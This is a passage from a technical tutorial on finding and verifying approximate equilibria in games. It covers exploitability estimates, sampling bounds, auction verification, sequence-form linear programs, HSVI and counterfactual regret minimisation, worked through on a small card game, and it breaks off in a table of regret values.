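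The share found can be much lower in larger games. In a version of no-limit hold'em with four betting options, Timbers and colleagues tested the learned responder against simple opponents whose exact exploitability is known. They also tested local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and estimates the rest with a rule written for poker. Against a random player, the learned responder found 99 percent of the possible gain and local best response found 65 percent. Against a player who always calls, the learned responder found only 69 percent and local best response found 99 percent, because its rule assumes this behaviour. When both methods give valid lower bounds, one can use the larger.

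In their chess experiment, the responder learned to beat an early version of a chess program but failed against versions with more training. The later program still lost to stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, so better responses existed. Timbers and colleagues think the responder won too rarely to learn from its wins. An estimate of exploitability may therefore be low only because the responder failed to learn.

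*AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a learned player's winnings in small poker games as a fraction of what an exact best response would win. This makes results comparable across opponents who are easy and hard to exploit. Unlike the percentages above, this fraction changes if one adds a constant to all payoffs, because it is a ratio of utilities instead of gains.

Matches against particular opponents provide even less information about ε. In Leduc, a near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 per game from the self-play policy, while a best response would win about 2.39. For the same reason, the comparison with baseline policies in *CyGym* cannot show that ε is small.

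Learned responses are still common. Holeček and Lisý computed exact values for three games, including Leduc and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. For two larger games, they trained 10 responders against each side of a fixed strategy pair, played 100,000 games with each responder, and added the best result against each side. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, this estimate was 0.168 for their method and 0.356 for the same learning algorithm without a learned model of the game. They found no difference between the two in head-to-head play.

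Holeček and Lisý consider the learned-response estimate more reliable than head-to-head results, and they compare only estimates made with the same amount of training. Even then, a strategy may have a lower estimate because it is harder for this kind of responder to exploit, rather than because its ε is smaller. The evidence for their method is stronger in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where it also did better by the exact measure.

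### Errors from sampling

In a large game, even the expected utility of a known pair of policies has to be estimated from simulated plays. Hoeffding's inequality says how many are enough. If payoffs lie in a range of width $R$, the average of $N$ independent plays differs from the true expected utility by more than $\eta$ with probability at most

$$2 e^{-2N\eta^2/R^2}.$$

For $R = 1$, an error of at most 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, we need $N \ge \ln(40)/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 18,400 plays. Halving the error takes four times as many plays. Payoffs in the card game have a range of 4, so an error of at most one cent takes 16 times as many plays as for $R = 1$, or about 295,000.

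A deviation gain is the difference between two utilities, so errors in either one affect it. Testing both policies with the same random events can reduce the total error. In the card game, suppose player 1 mixes RR and RF equally and we want to know how much better player 2 does with M than with P. Using the same card and the same player 1 policy in both tests reduces the variance of the difference by about a third, partly because player 2's choice makes no difference when player 1 folds. The benefit can be much larger. In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) used this method to compare bids and reduced the number of samples from 200,000 to 10,000.

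Choosing the best of many estimated responses introduces a bias, because the response with the highest average tends to be one that was lucky in the test. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin, so every response has an expected utility of zero. We test 10 responses in 100 separate games each. Each average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the highest of the 10 will be about 0.15 on average. We would therefore report a deviation gain of about 0.15 when the true gain is zero.

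The simplest remedy is to choose a response with one set of plays and estimate its utility with a new set. Subtracting Hoeffding's margin from the new estimate of the gain gives a lower bound that holds with the chosen confidence. Another remedy is to use enough plays to make all the estimates accurate at once. For 10 responses, this takes about 30,000 plays per response instead of 18,400.

With 100,000 games per responder, the bias in Holeček and Lisý's estimates should be small (at most about 0.005 for each side if payoffs run from −1 to 1), so missed responses are the more serious concern. Rudolph and colleagues dealt with a related bias when they compared learning algorithms, because the lowest exploitability among many runs is partly luck. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, then reran the five best with new random seeds.

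The estimated gain can be too low because the search missed the best response, or too high because the chosen response's sampled payoff was partly luck. If both errors are present, the estimate is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the true gain.

### Upper bounds from extra information

Proving that ε is small requires bounding the gain from every deviation, including those that no search has found. One approach is to solve an easier problem for the deviating player, for example one in which the player sees hidden information. The extra information can only raise the best-response utility, so the resulting gain is an upper bound on the true gain.

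Suppose player 2 could see the card before responding to a raise in the equal mixture of the card game. She would pass on red and meet on black, and her expected utility would be ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 0.25, a gain of 0.625 over her current −0.375. This gain is a valid upper bound on the true gain of 0.125, but it is five times as large because most of the improvement comes from seeing the card. Timbers and colleagues avoid searching from the true situation because the responder would then act on information it shouldn't have, and its winnings would no longer be a lower bound.

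### Verifying an auction equilibrium

In auctions with continuous valuations, a program can compute a bidder's gain at only finitely many valuations, but an interim ε has to cover all of them. Bosshard and colleagues solve this problem with a convexity argument for combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on bundles of items. Their algorithm first searches for good strategies in a simplified set, then verifies the result against all possible bids. They point out that without the second phase, a program that allowed only bids of zero would immediately report an exact equilibrium.

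The argument assumes that a bidder's utility is linear in her valuation, that valuations are bounded, and that they are independent across bidders. For a bidder who wants only one bundle, it works like this:

1. If the bidder's bid is fixed, her expected utility is her valuation times her probability of winning, minus her expected payment. Neither the probability nor the payment depends on her valuation, so the graph of her utility against her valuation is a straight line.
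2. Her best-response utility at each valuation is the highest of these lines, so it is convex. Between two grid points, it therefore lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at those points.
3. The strategy under test uses the same bid for all valuations from one grid point up to the next. Its utility is therefore also a straight line on that interval.
4. The difference between two straight lines is largest at an end of the interval. Checking both ends of every interval gives an upper bound on the gain at every valuation.

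We can try this on the earlier two-bidder auction in which the winner pays her own bid. In equilibrium, both bid half their valuations, and a bidder with valuation $v$ earns $v^2/2$ on average. Suppose one bidder instead rounds her valuation down to the nearest tenth and bids half of that. Her bid is still optimal when her valuation is a multiple of a tenth, so a test at only those valuations would measure a gain of zero.

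Between 0.4 and 0.5, however, she bids 0.2 and earns $0.4(v - 0.2)$. Extended to $v = 0.5$, this line reaches 0.12, while the best-response utility is 0.125, so the upper bound for the interval is 0.005. No valid bound can be lower, because her true gain approaches 0.005 as her valuation approaches 0.5. Every other interval gives the same bound, and a grid ten times finer would reduce it by a factor of 100.

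Bosshard and colleagues prove a similar result for bidders who want several bundles. They first tested the method on auctions with two items and three bidders, where two bidders each want one item and the third wants both. They ran their algorithm 50 times in each of 16 such settings, with a target ε of 0.00001. Every run reached the target, and the median running time was 107 seconds. In eight settings, valuations were correlated and the theorem did not apply, so they reported only a lower bound on ε, the largest gain found on a dense grid. In the other eight, they computed both a lower and an upper bound, which agreed to within the computer's rounding error at 8,192 grid points.

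They then tried auctions with eight items and six bidders, each of whom wanted two different bundles. Four of the bidders had valuations of up to 1, and the other two had valuations of up to 2.

| Payment rule | Upper bound on ε | Computing time (core-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Winners pay their bids | 0.0097 | 3.2 |
| Winners pay their bids | 0.0019 | 198 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0091 | 158 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0019 | 3,921 |

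VCG-nearest is a more complicated rule that is common in practice. Verification took about three quarters of the time in the longest run. A core-hour is one hour of work by one processor core.

These figures are upper bounds only if the utilities at the grid points are correct. Bosshard and colleagues estimated these utilities from up to 200,000 samples each and looked for the best bids with a local search, which can miss them. They used large samples instead of computing confidence intervals. In the small auctions, repeated runs gave almost the same ε, with a standard deviation below 0.000001. This suggests the sampling error was small, but the results would also be consistent if the local search missed the same bid every time.

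*Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* criticises the earlier theory for leaving out both errors and derives bounds that include them. Its method needs only samples of valuations and bids. It tests alternative bids on a grid and takes the largest average gain over the samples. A bidder's payoff jumps when her bid passes a rival's, so a bid between two grid points could be much better than either. The proof limits how many of these jumps can fall within any short range of bids, which requires that bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as valuations rise. If they changed too slowly, rivals with many different valuations would bid nearly the same amount, and a tiny increase could beat them all.

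Under these conditions, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples. With independent valuations, the method gives an upper bound on the interim ε that holds with high probability. With correlated valuations, each type has a different belief about its rivals, and samples from a continuous distribution almost never repeat a type. The method therefore groups similar types and adds an error term for the differences between their beliefs, which gives an upper bound on the ex ante ε.

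## Solving zero-sum games by linear programming

A player in a zero-sum game can look for a good strategy without predicting what the opponent will do. Player 1 finds the lowest expected payoff each of his mixed strategies can give him, then picks the strategy for which it is highest. In the card game, RR and RF each guarantee him only 0, because player 2 can always meet against RR and always pass against RF. Playing RR with probability 1/3 and RF with probability 2/3 guarantees him an expected payoff of 1/3.

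Player 2 can likewise look for the mixed strategy that keeps player 1's best reply as low as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both searches end at the same number:

$$\max_{\sigma_1} \min_{\pi_2} U_1(\sigma_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\sigma_2} \max_{\pi_1} U_1(\pi_1, \sigma_2).$$

This is the minimax theorem, and the number is called the value of the game. If $\sigma_1$ attains the maximum on the left and $\sigma_2$ the minimum on the right, player 1 earns the value and neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Any such $\sigma_1$ forms an equilibrium with any such $\sigma_2$, so the players don't have to coordinate on one of several equilibria, as they would in the meeting game.

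### The program over policies

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and computers can solve it in time polynomial in its size. Player 1's search becomes a linear program if we add a variable $v$ for the guarantee:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\pi_1} \sigma_1(\pi_1)\, U_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ge v \ \text{ for every } \pi_2, \qquad \sum_{\pi_1} \sigma_1(\pi_1) = 1, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge 0.$$

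Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. The dual of player 1's program is the linear program for player 2's search, and its variables include the probabilities of her policies. A standard theorem guarantees that the two programs have the same optimal value, which proves the minimax theorem. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) traces this connection to von Neumann and George Dantzig in the late 1940s.

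The program has a variable for each of player 1's policies, in addition to $v$, and an inequality for each of player 2's policies. For the card game, that is four policy variables and two inequalities, but for the five-step POSG with two signals and two actions, it is $2^{62}$ of each.

### Sequences instead of policies

Many policies differ only in how they combine actions at observations that cannot occur in the same game, such as red and black. The sequence form avoids listing these combinations. A sequence lists a player's own actions up to some point and the observations at which the player took them. Let $ha$ be the sequence that ends with action $a$ at observation $h$, and let $\varnothing$ be the empty sequence, for a player who has not yet acted.

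The realisation weight $w_i(ha)$ is the product of the probabilities with which player $i$ chooses the actions in the sequence. It is the player's own contribution to the probability that play gets that far. Realisation weights satisfy

$$w_i(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad \sum_a w_i(ha) = w_i(\text{prev}(h)) \ \text{ for every } h, \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where $\text{prev}(h)$ is the player's sequence just before observing $h$. With perfect recall there is only one such sequence. The weight that arrives at an observation is divided among the actions there. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy these constraints come from a behavioural policy, which chooses $a$ at $h$ with probability $w_i(ha)/w_i(\text{prev}(h))$, as in the conversion behind Kuhn's theorem.

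In the five-step POSG, each player has 2 + 8 + 32 + 128 + 512 = 682 histories of signals and own actions. Each history allows two actions, so, counting the empty sequence, there are 1,365 weights instead of $2^{62}$ probabilities.

For a sequence $k$ of player 1 and a sequence $l$ of player 2, let $G(k, l)$ be the sum, over all courses of play that end with these two sequences, of player 1's utility times the probability of the chance events. If no course of play ends with them, $G(k,l)$ is zero. Player 1's expected utility is then

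$$U_1 = \sum_{k, l} w_1(k)\, G(k, l)\, w_2(l).$$

This is linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed. It would not be linear in the action probabilities of a behavioural policy, because when a player acts several times, the probabilities of those actions are multiplied together.

### Deriving the program

Suppose player 1's weights are fixed. Player 2 minimises a linear expression in her weights, subject to linear constraints, so her best response is itself a linear program. Its dual has a variable $v(h)$ for each of her observations:

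$$v(h) \le \sum_k w_1(k)\, G(k, ha) + \sum_{h':\ \text{prev}(h') = ha} v(h') \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and } a.$$

The right-hand side is what player 1 earns if she chooses $a$ at $h$, made up of payoffs from games that end there and the values of the observations that may follow. She picks the action that makes it smallest, so $v(h)$ can't exceed any of these amounts. The inequalities describe the same backward pass that computes a best response, with values weighted by the probability of reaching each observation instead of divided by it. The total guarantee is

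$$v = \sum_k w_1(k)\, G(k, \varnothing) + \sum_{h:\ \text{prev}(h) = \varnothing} v(h).$$

The inequalities are linear in player 1's weights $w_1$ as well as in the values, so we can maximise $v$ over both together instead of holding $w_1$ fixed. Solving this single linear program gives an optimal strategy for player 1, and solving its dual gives one for player 2.

A player never has more sequences than the game tree has nodes, so the size of the program grows in proportion to the tree. I. V. Romanovskii published this result in 1962, but according to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo independently found a polynomial-time method in 1992. They used sequences for one player but policies for the other. This could require exponentially many inequalities, so their algorithm generated them only as needed. Von Stengel's 1996 version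 uses sequences for both players.

### The card game as a linear program

Let $x$ be the probability that player 1 raises on red and $y$ the probability that he raises on black. He acts only once per game, so these are also realisation weights, and the weights of folding are $1-x$ and $1-y$. Each colour has probability 1/2, which gives these entries of $G$:

| Player 1's sequence | Game ends with a fold | Player 2 meets | Player 2 passes |
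|---|---|---|---|
| Raise on red | | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fold on red | 1/2 | | |
| Raise on black | | −1 | 1/2 |
| Fold on black | −1/2 | | |

Player 2 has one observation that matters, "player 1 has raised". Its value is at most $x - y$, from meeting, and at most $(x+y)/2$, from passing. Folds contribute $(1-x)/2 - (1-y)/2 = (y-x)/2$. Adding this to both bounds leaves a program with three variables:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \le \frac{x-y}{2}, \qquad v \le y, \qquad 0 \le x, y \le 1.$$

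Raising $x$ relaxes the first inequality and doesn't affect the second, so $x = 1$ is optimal. Raising $y$ tightens the first and relaxes the second, so the best $y$ makes the two bounds on $v$ equal, which gives $(1-y)/2 = y$. The solution is $x = 1$, $y = 1/3$ and $v = 1/3$, the equilibrium found earlier.

The dual solution proves that no larger $v$ is possible. If we multiply the first inequality by 2/3 and the second by 1/3, then add them, the terms in $y$ cancel and leave $v \le x/3$, which is at most 1/3. These multipliers are player 2's equilibrium probabilities of meeting and passing.

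### From solver tolerance to epsilon

Most solvers work with rounded decimals and accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a solver rounds to four places and returns $y = 0.3333$ for player 1 and a probability of 0.6667 that player 2 meets. Player 1's strategy guarantees him 0.3333, and player 2's strategy limits him to at most 0.33335. The two deviation gains sum to the difference between these guarantees, 0.00005. The larger gain, which is ε, is about 0.000033.

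In games with more steps, the errors can add up. Suppose player 1's weights are valid but the solver may violate each inequality for $v(h)$ by up to $\delta$. For any policy of player 2, multiplying each inequality by her weight for the sequence $ha$ and adding them all cancels the intermediate values. This shows that the reported $v$ exceeds the true expected utility by at most $\delta$ times the number of observations at which her policy may have to act. In the five-step POSG that number is 62. If both players' programs have a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and report the same value, the pair is an ε-BNE for an ε of 0.000124. This is a worst-case figure, so it is better to convert the weights into valid policies and compute the best responses directly.

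A strategy with a small ex ante ε can still play poorly at rarely reached observations. If the weight reaching an observation is $10^{-8}$ and the solver's tolerance is $10^{-6}$, the action probabilities there are ratios of rounding errors. Even an exact solution may leave play at unreached observations arbitrary. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) addresses this second problem by requiring positive probability for every action. It computes proper equilibria, which are limits of play in which mistakes that lose more are much rarer than mistakes that lose less. At an observation with $m$ actions, the allowed probabilities form a polytope that can have $m!$ corners, but the paper describes it with $m^2$ extra variables.

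### General-sum games and Lemke's algorithm

The sequence form also works for general-sum games, with separate payoffs $G_1$ and $G_2$, but a single linear program no longer suffices. Let $u_i$ be the best-response utility of player $i$. The sum of the deviation gains is

$$g_1 + g_2 = u_1 + u_2 - \sum_{k,l} w_1(k)\,\big[G_1(k,l) + G_2(k,l)\big]\, w_2(l).$$

This sum is zero at an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the bracket vanishes, leaving a linear expression to minimise. In other games the sum contains products of the two players' weights.

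The equilibrium conditions then form a linear complementarity problem. It has linear constraints and also requires, for each sequence, that the sequence's weight is zero or its last action is a best choice at the observation where it is taken.

*Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) applies Carlton Lemke's 1965 algorithm. The algorithm adds an artificial variable $z$ that makes the conditions easy to satisfy at first, then changes one variable at a time until $z$ reaches zero. The older Lemke–Howson algorithm doesn't fit the sequence form, because it starts by dropping the condition for one whole policy, which may involve several sequences.

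von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, gave a version whose steps have a direct meaning. The players start from any pair of strategies. At each point on the path, a share $z$ of their play follows the starting pair, and the remaining share goes to best responses against the opponent's current strategy.

The card game illustrates this, although it is zero-sum. Suppose player 1 starts by raising half the time on each colour, and player 2 starts by meeting a raise half the time.

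| $z$ | Raise on red | Raise on black | Meet | What ends the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | Player 1 becomes indifferent on black |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 to 1/3 | 2/3 | Bluffing falls to its minimum, $z/2$ |
| 2/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 to 3/4 | 1/3 to 1/4 | 2/3 to 3/4 | Player 2 becomes indifferent |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 to 2/3 | Player 1 becomes indifferent on black |
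| 1/2 to 0 | 3/4 to 1 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 2/3 | $z$ reaches zero |

The path ends at the exact equilibrium. Stopping earlier gives an approximate equilibrium, because only the share $z$ of a player's strategy can fall short of a best response. A player can therefore gain at most $z$ times the range of utilities by deviating. In larger games, $z$ may rise temporarily before it reaches zero.

If the starting strategies give every action positive probability, the equilibrium is normal-form perfect, meaning it is robust against certain small mistakes. In experiments by von Stengel and colleagues, the sequence form remained practical for larger games, but a table of policies did not.

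Path-following can take exponentially many steps, and since the general-sum problem is PPAD-hard, no known method avoids exponential time in every case. Von Stengel reports that Lemke–Howson takes exponential time on specially constructed games, even some zero-sum ones, but he considers these untypical and thinks numerical stability matters more in practice. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) replaces the piecewise linear path with smooth ones.

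### Upper and lower bounds in one-sided games

A linear program as large as the game tree is still too large for many POSGs. At ten steps, the example with two signals and two actions has about a million complete sequences per player, and $G$ has about $10^{12}$ entries. If the game has no last step, the tree is infinite.

One alternative is to compute an upper and a lower bound on the value and improve both until they differ by at most ε. This is easiest in a one-sided POSG, where one player sees the state and everything the other has seen and done. The uninformed player needs only a belief about the state, which the informed player can work out. This avoids the endless beliefs about beliefs that arise in general POSGs. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, point out that the model suits security problems. A defender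 who doesn't know what an attacker has learned can assume the attacker is fully informed, and the resulting strategy gives at least the same guarantee against attackers who know less.

Let $V(b)$ be the uninformed player's equilibrium utility at belief $b$. If her strategy is fixed, an opponent who sees the state can minimise her utility separately in each state. Her guarantee is the average of these minimums, weighted by her belief, so its graph is a straight line (or a plane, with more than two states). $V$ is the highest of all these lines and is therefore convex. This gives two simple ways to bound it:

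- Any finite set of her strategies gives a lower bound, namely the highest of their lines.
- Known upper limits at a few beliefs give an upper bound everywhere, because a convex function lies on or below the straight line between two of its points.

After a raise in the card game, player 2 does not know the card's color. If it is red with probability $\rho$, she gets $2 - 4\rho$ by meeting and −1 by passing. Suppose an algorithm has stored only her option to meet and the exact values when she is certain of the color, 2 at $\rho = 0$ and −1 at $\rho = 1$. The lower bound is then $2 - 4\rho$, and the upper bound is the line through the two exact values, $2 - 3\rho$. At the equilibrium belief, $\rho = 3/4$, the lower bound is −1 and the upper bound is −0.25. Computing the exact value at this belief lowers the upper bound there to −1, equal to the lower bound.

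Horák and colleagues choose which beliefs to work on by adapting heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a method for one-player problems:

1. Start at the initial belief and solve the one-step game there twice by linear programming, once with the upper bound and once with the lower bound as the value of the future.
2. Let the uninformed player act on the upper bound and the informed player on the lower bound, so that both are optimistic.
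3. Move to a possible next belief where the bounds are still too far apart, giving more weight to likely beliefs, and repeat.
4. Once the gap is small enough for that depth, go back along the path and tighten the bounds at each belief.
5. Start again from the initial belief until the gap there is at most ε.

The search can stop at a finite depth because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an uncertainty of 1 at step 90 adds less than 0.01 to the uncertainty at the start. With a factor of 0.999, the same reduction takes about 4,600 steps.

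The final lower bound comes with a strategy that guarantees the uninformed player at least that much, and the final upper bound comes with a strategy for the informed player that holds her to at most that much. The players' gains from deviating sum to the difference between the strategies' actual guarantees, which is at most the gap between the bounds. If the gap is ε, the strategies therefore form an ε-equilibrium, and they may also form one for a smaller ε.

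Horák and colleagues solved pursuit-evasion, patrolling and search games with as many as 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions in their tests. Horák and Bosanský extend the approach in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations* to games in which both players lack information but each can reconstruct the other's belief. They closely approximate the value of games with hundreds of states. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* covers games without discounting that end when play reaches a target, and solves a series of versions with limited depth.

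### An adversary who chooses the observations

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) applies this method to attacks on a decision-maker's sensors. In a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), an adversary sees the true state and chooses the agent's observation from a set allowed in that state. The agent then acts, and the adversary tries to minimise the agent's total reward. Both players may use their full histories, whereas earlier work mostly considered policies that ignore the past.

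The players in an SA-MDP move in turn, while the solver for one-sided POSGs expects simultaneous moves. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore split each step in two. In the first half the adversary picks a report and the agent has only a dummy action, and in the second half the agent acts and the adversary has only a dummy action. Because the game now has twice as many steps, they replace the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\sqrt\gamma$ and divide the rewards by $\sqrt\gamma$. The reward in step $t$, counting from zero, then has the weight

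$$(\sqrt\gamma)^{2t+1} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma} = \gamma^t,$$

as in the original game. They prove that an ε-Nash pair in either game corresponds to one in the other, and that their version of HSVI stops with a gap of at most ε and returns such a pair.

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested the method on random game trees, stopping when the gap was within about 0.01:

| Depth | States | Time | Searches from the start |
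|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 s | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 s | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 s | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 s | 18,000 |

The times for depths 4 to 8 are averages over five random trees. The depth-10 run used one processor core and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Adding two levels multiplied the time by about 18 to 42, so the method's running time still grows exponentially when histories rarely lead to equivalent situations.

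The method does much better when many situations can be merged. It solved a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway in 2.07 seconds. The final bounds on the game's value were 0.816584 and 0.816861, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε below 0.0003, apart from solver error. The agent would earn about 0.857 without an adversary, and about 0.759 if both players had to ignore the past. Memory helped the agent here, but it can also help the adversary. In a two-step example that Kaplowitz and colleagues solved by hand, the value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both players could use their histories.

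### When neither player sees the state

In a general zero-sum POSG, no single belief about the state is enough for planning. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the occupancy state, the probability distribution over pairs of private histories that results from the players' policies so far. Neither player knows the occupancy state during the game, because neither knows the other's policy, but an algorithm that plans for both players in advance can compute it. The occupancy state and the players' policies for the next step together determine the expected reward and the next occupancy state.

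Nearby occupancy states have similar values. If two occupancy states differ in where they put 1 percent of the probability, their values differ by at most 1 percent of the largest possible difference in the remaining total reward. A bound computed at one occupancy state therefore gives a slightly looser bound at nearby ones, and finitely many stored bounds can cover the whole space.

However, solving the last step first and working backwards can produce the wrong strategy. Suppose that in matching pennies player 1 chooses first, in secret, by tossing a fair coin. Heads and tails are then equally good for player 2, so solving her step alone could return the strategy of always showing heads, which player 1 can exploit by changing his earlier choice. Delage and colleagues avoid this by storing a strategy with each bound. Their linear programs then mix the stored strategies so that the guarantee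 holds from the start of the game. When the bounds at the start differ by at most ε, the two stored strategies form an ε-equilibrium, and the algorithm provably reaches this point in finite time.

They compared it with the sequence-form program on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of one hour. Their algorithm stopped when its gap was below 1 percent of the largest possible difference in total reward:

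| Game | Steps | Sequence-form program | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 1 s | 6 s |
| Competitive Tiger | 3 | 48 s | 3.8% gap after an hour |
| Competitive Tiger | 4 | 14 min | 4.8% gap after an hour |
| Competitive Tiger | 5 | no result | 53.3% gap after an hour |
| Recycling Robot | 3 | 1 s | 4 min |
| Recycling Robot | 4 | 13 s | 4.9% gap after an hour |
| Recycling Robot | 5 | no result | 10.7% gap after an hour |
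| Recycling Robot | 6 | no result | 45.5% gap after an hour |

Competitive Tiger has only two states, but each player has four actions and three signals. With four steps there are up to 48 million pairs of complete sequences, and with five steps up to 6.9 billion, which helps explain why the linear program failed. In these and three other games, whenever the linear program finished, it was exact and at least as fast as HSVI. But HSVI still returns strategies with a known guarantee when the linear program returns nothing, although a gap of about 50 percent is of little practical use. HSVI did best on five-step Recycling Robot, where the players' actions affect separate parts of the state and the algorithm can merge many equivalent histories.

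## Approaching equilibrium by repeated play and regret

One can simulate two players who play the game repeatedly, adjusting each player's strategy after every round, instead of solving a large linear program. This requires storing only a few numbers for each action at each observation. In a zero-sum game, if both players learn well enough from past rounds, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

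### Regret and average strategies

Let $\sigma_i^t$ be player $i$'s strategy in round $t$. Player 1's regret after $T$ rounds is what the best single policy would have earned over those rounds, minus what player 1 actually earned:

$$R_1^T = \max_{\pi_1} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ U_1(\pi_1, \sigma_2^t) - U_1(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2^t) \big].$$

Player 2's regret has the same form, and dividing by $T$ gives the average regret. The comparison policy is chosen in hindsight but must be the same in every round. A player who adapts well can do better than every fixed policy, so regret can be negative.

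Let $\bar\sigma_i$ be player $i$'s average strategy, which draws one of the $T$ rounds at random before play and then follows the strategy from that round. Expected utility is linear in each player's mixed strategy, so a policy's average utility against $\sigma_2^1, \ldots, \sigma_2^T$ equals its utility against $\bar\sigma_2$. When we add the two regrets in a zero-sum game, the utilities that the players actually earned cancel. This leaves

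$$\frac{R_1^T + R_2^T}{T} = \max_{\pi_1} U_1(\pi_1, \bar\sigma_2) - \min_{\pi_2} U_1(\bar\sigma_1, \pi_2) = g_1(\bar\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) + g_2(\bar\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2).$$

The larger of the two gains is at most their sum, which equals the sum of the two average regrets. The average strategies therefore form an ε-BNE with ε at most that sum. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, state the result as this equality. The result applies only to the average strategies, and the strategies in the last round may be far from an equilibrium even when both regrets are small.

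In a game of several steps, averaging a player's action probabilities separately at each observation gives the wrong strategy. Suppose that in round 1 a player always raises, and always calls if the opponent raises again. In round 2 the player raises only a tenth of the time and never calls. The average strategy follows each of these half the time, so it raises with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If the opponent then raises again, it calls with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 91 percent, whereas averaging the two calling probabilities directly gives 50 percent.

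The correct formula weights each round by the probability that the player's own actions lead to the observation:

$$\bar\beta_i(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_t w_i^t(\text{prev}(h))\, \beta_i^t(a \mid h)}{\sum_t w_i^t(\text{prev}(h))}.$$

Here $w_i^t$ is the realisation weight in round $t$, so the formula is the conversion behind Kuhn's theorem again.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

There are usually far too many policies to track the regret of each one. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that it is enough to keep regret low at each observation separately. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), assigns a value to each action $a$ at each observation $h$:

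$$v_i(h, a) = \sum_{x \in h} P_{-i}(x)\, u_i(x, a).$$

The sum covers the situations $x$ that player $i$ cannot tell apart at $h$. $P_{-i}(x)$ is the contribution of chance and the opponent to the probability of reaching $x$. $u_i(x,a)$ is player $i$'s expected utility from taking $a$ at $x$ if both players follow their current policies afterwards.

The value is "counterfactual" because it leaves out player $i$'s own probability of reaching $h$, as if the player had tried to get there. If that probability were included, an observation the player currently avoids would have zero weight, and the player could never learn how to act there.

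The regret for an action in one round is its value minus the average value of the actions under the current policy. CFR adds these up over the rounds to get a total $R(h,a)$. It then sets the next policy by regret matching, which makes each action's probability proportional to the positive part of its total:

$$\beta_i(a \mid h) = \frac{\max(R(h,a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(h,b), 0)}.$$

If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

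To see why separate updates suffice, suppose a player switches from the current policy to a fixed policy $\pi$ one step at a time, starting with the first. Each switch changes the action at only one step, and the player still follows the current policy at all later steps. The total gain is the sum of the regrets for $\pi$'s actions at the observations that $\pi$ allows the player to reach. The player's overall regret is therefore at most the sum, over all observations, of the largest positive total regret at each.

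Regret matching keeps each total small for a simple reason. If we multiply each action's positive total by its regret in the next round and add up the products, the result is always zero. The sum of the squared positive totals can therefore grow only through the squares of the new regrets, which have a fixed limit. After $T$ rounds, no total exceeds a constant times $\sqrt T$. Zinkevich and colleagues obtain

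$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta_i\, |H_i| \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the range of player $i$'s utilities, $|H_i|$ the number of the player's observations and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

### Nine rounds of the card game

Suppose both players start by playing uniformly at random and update simultaneously. On red in round 1, raising is worth ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 0.75 and folding is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. The current policy averages 0.625, so the regret is 0.125 for raising and −0.125 for folding. After a raise, player 2 faces red and black with weight ¼ each. Meeting is worth ¼ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = 0, and passing is worth −½.

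| Observation | Action | Value, round 1 | Regret, round 1 | Value, round 2 | Regret, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | raise | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Red | fold | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| Black | raise | −0.25 | 0.125 | −1 | 0 | 0.125 |
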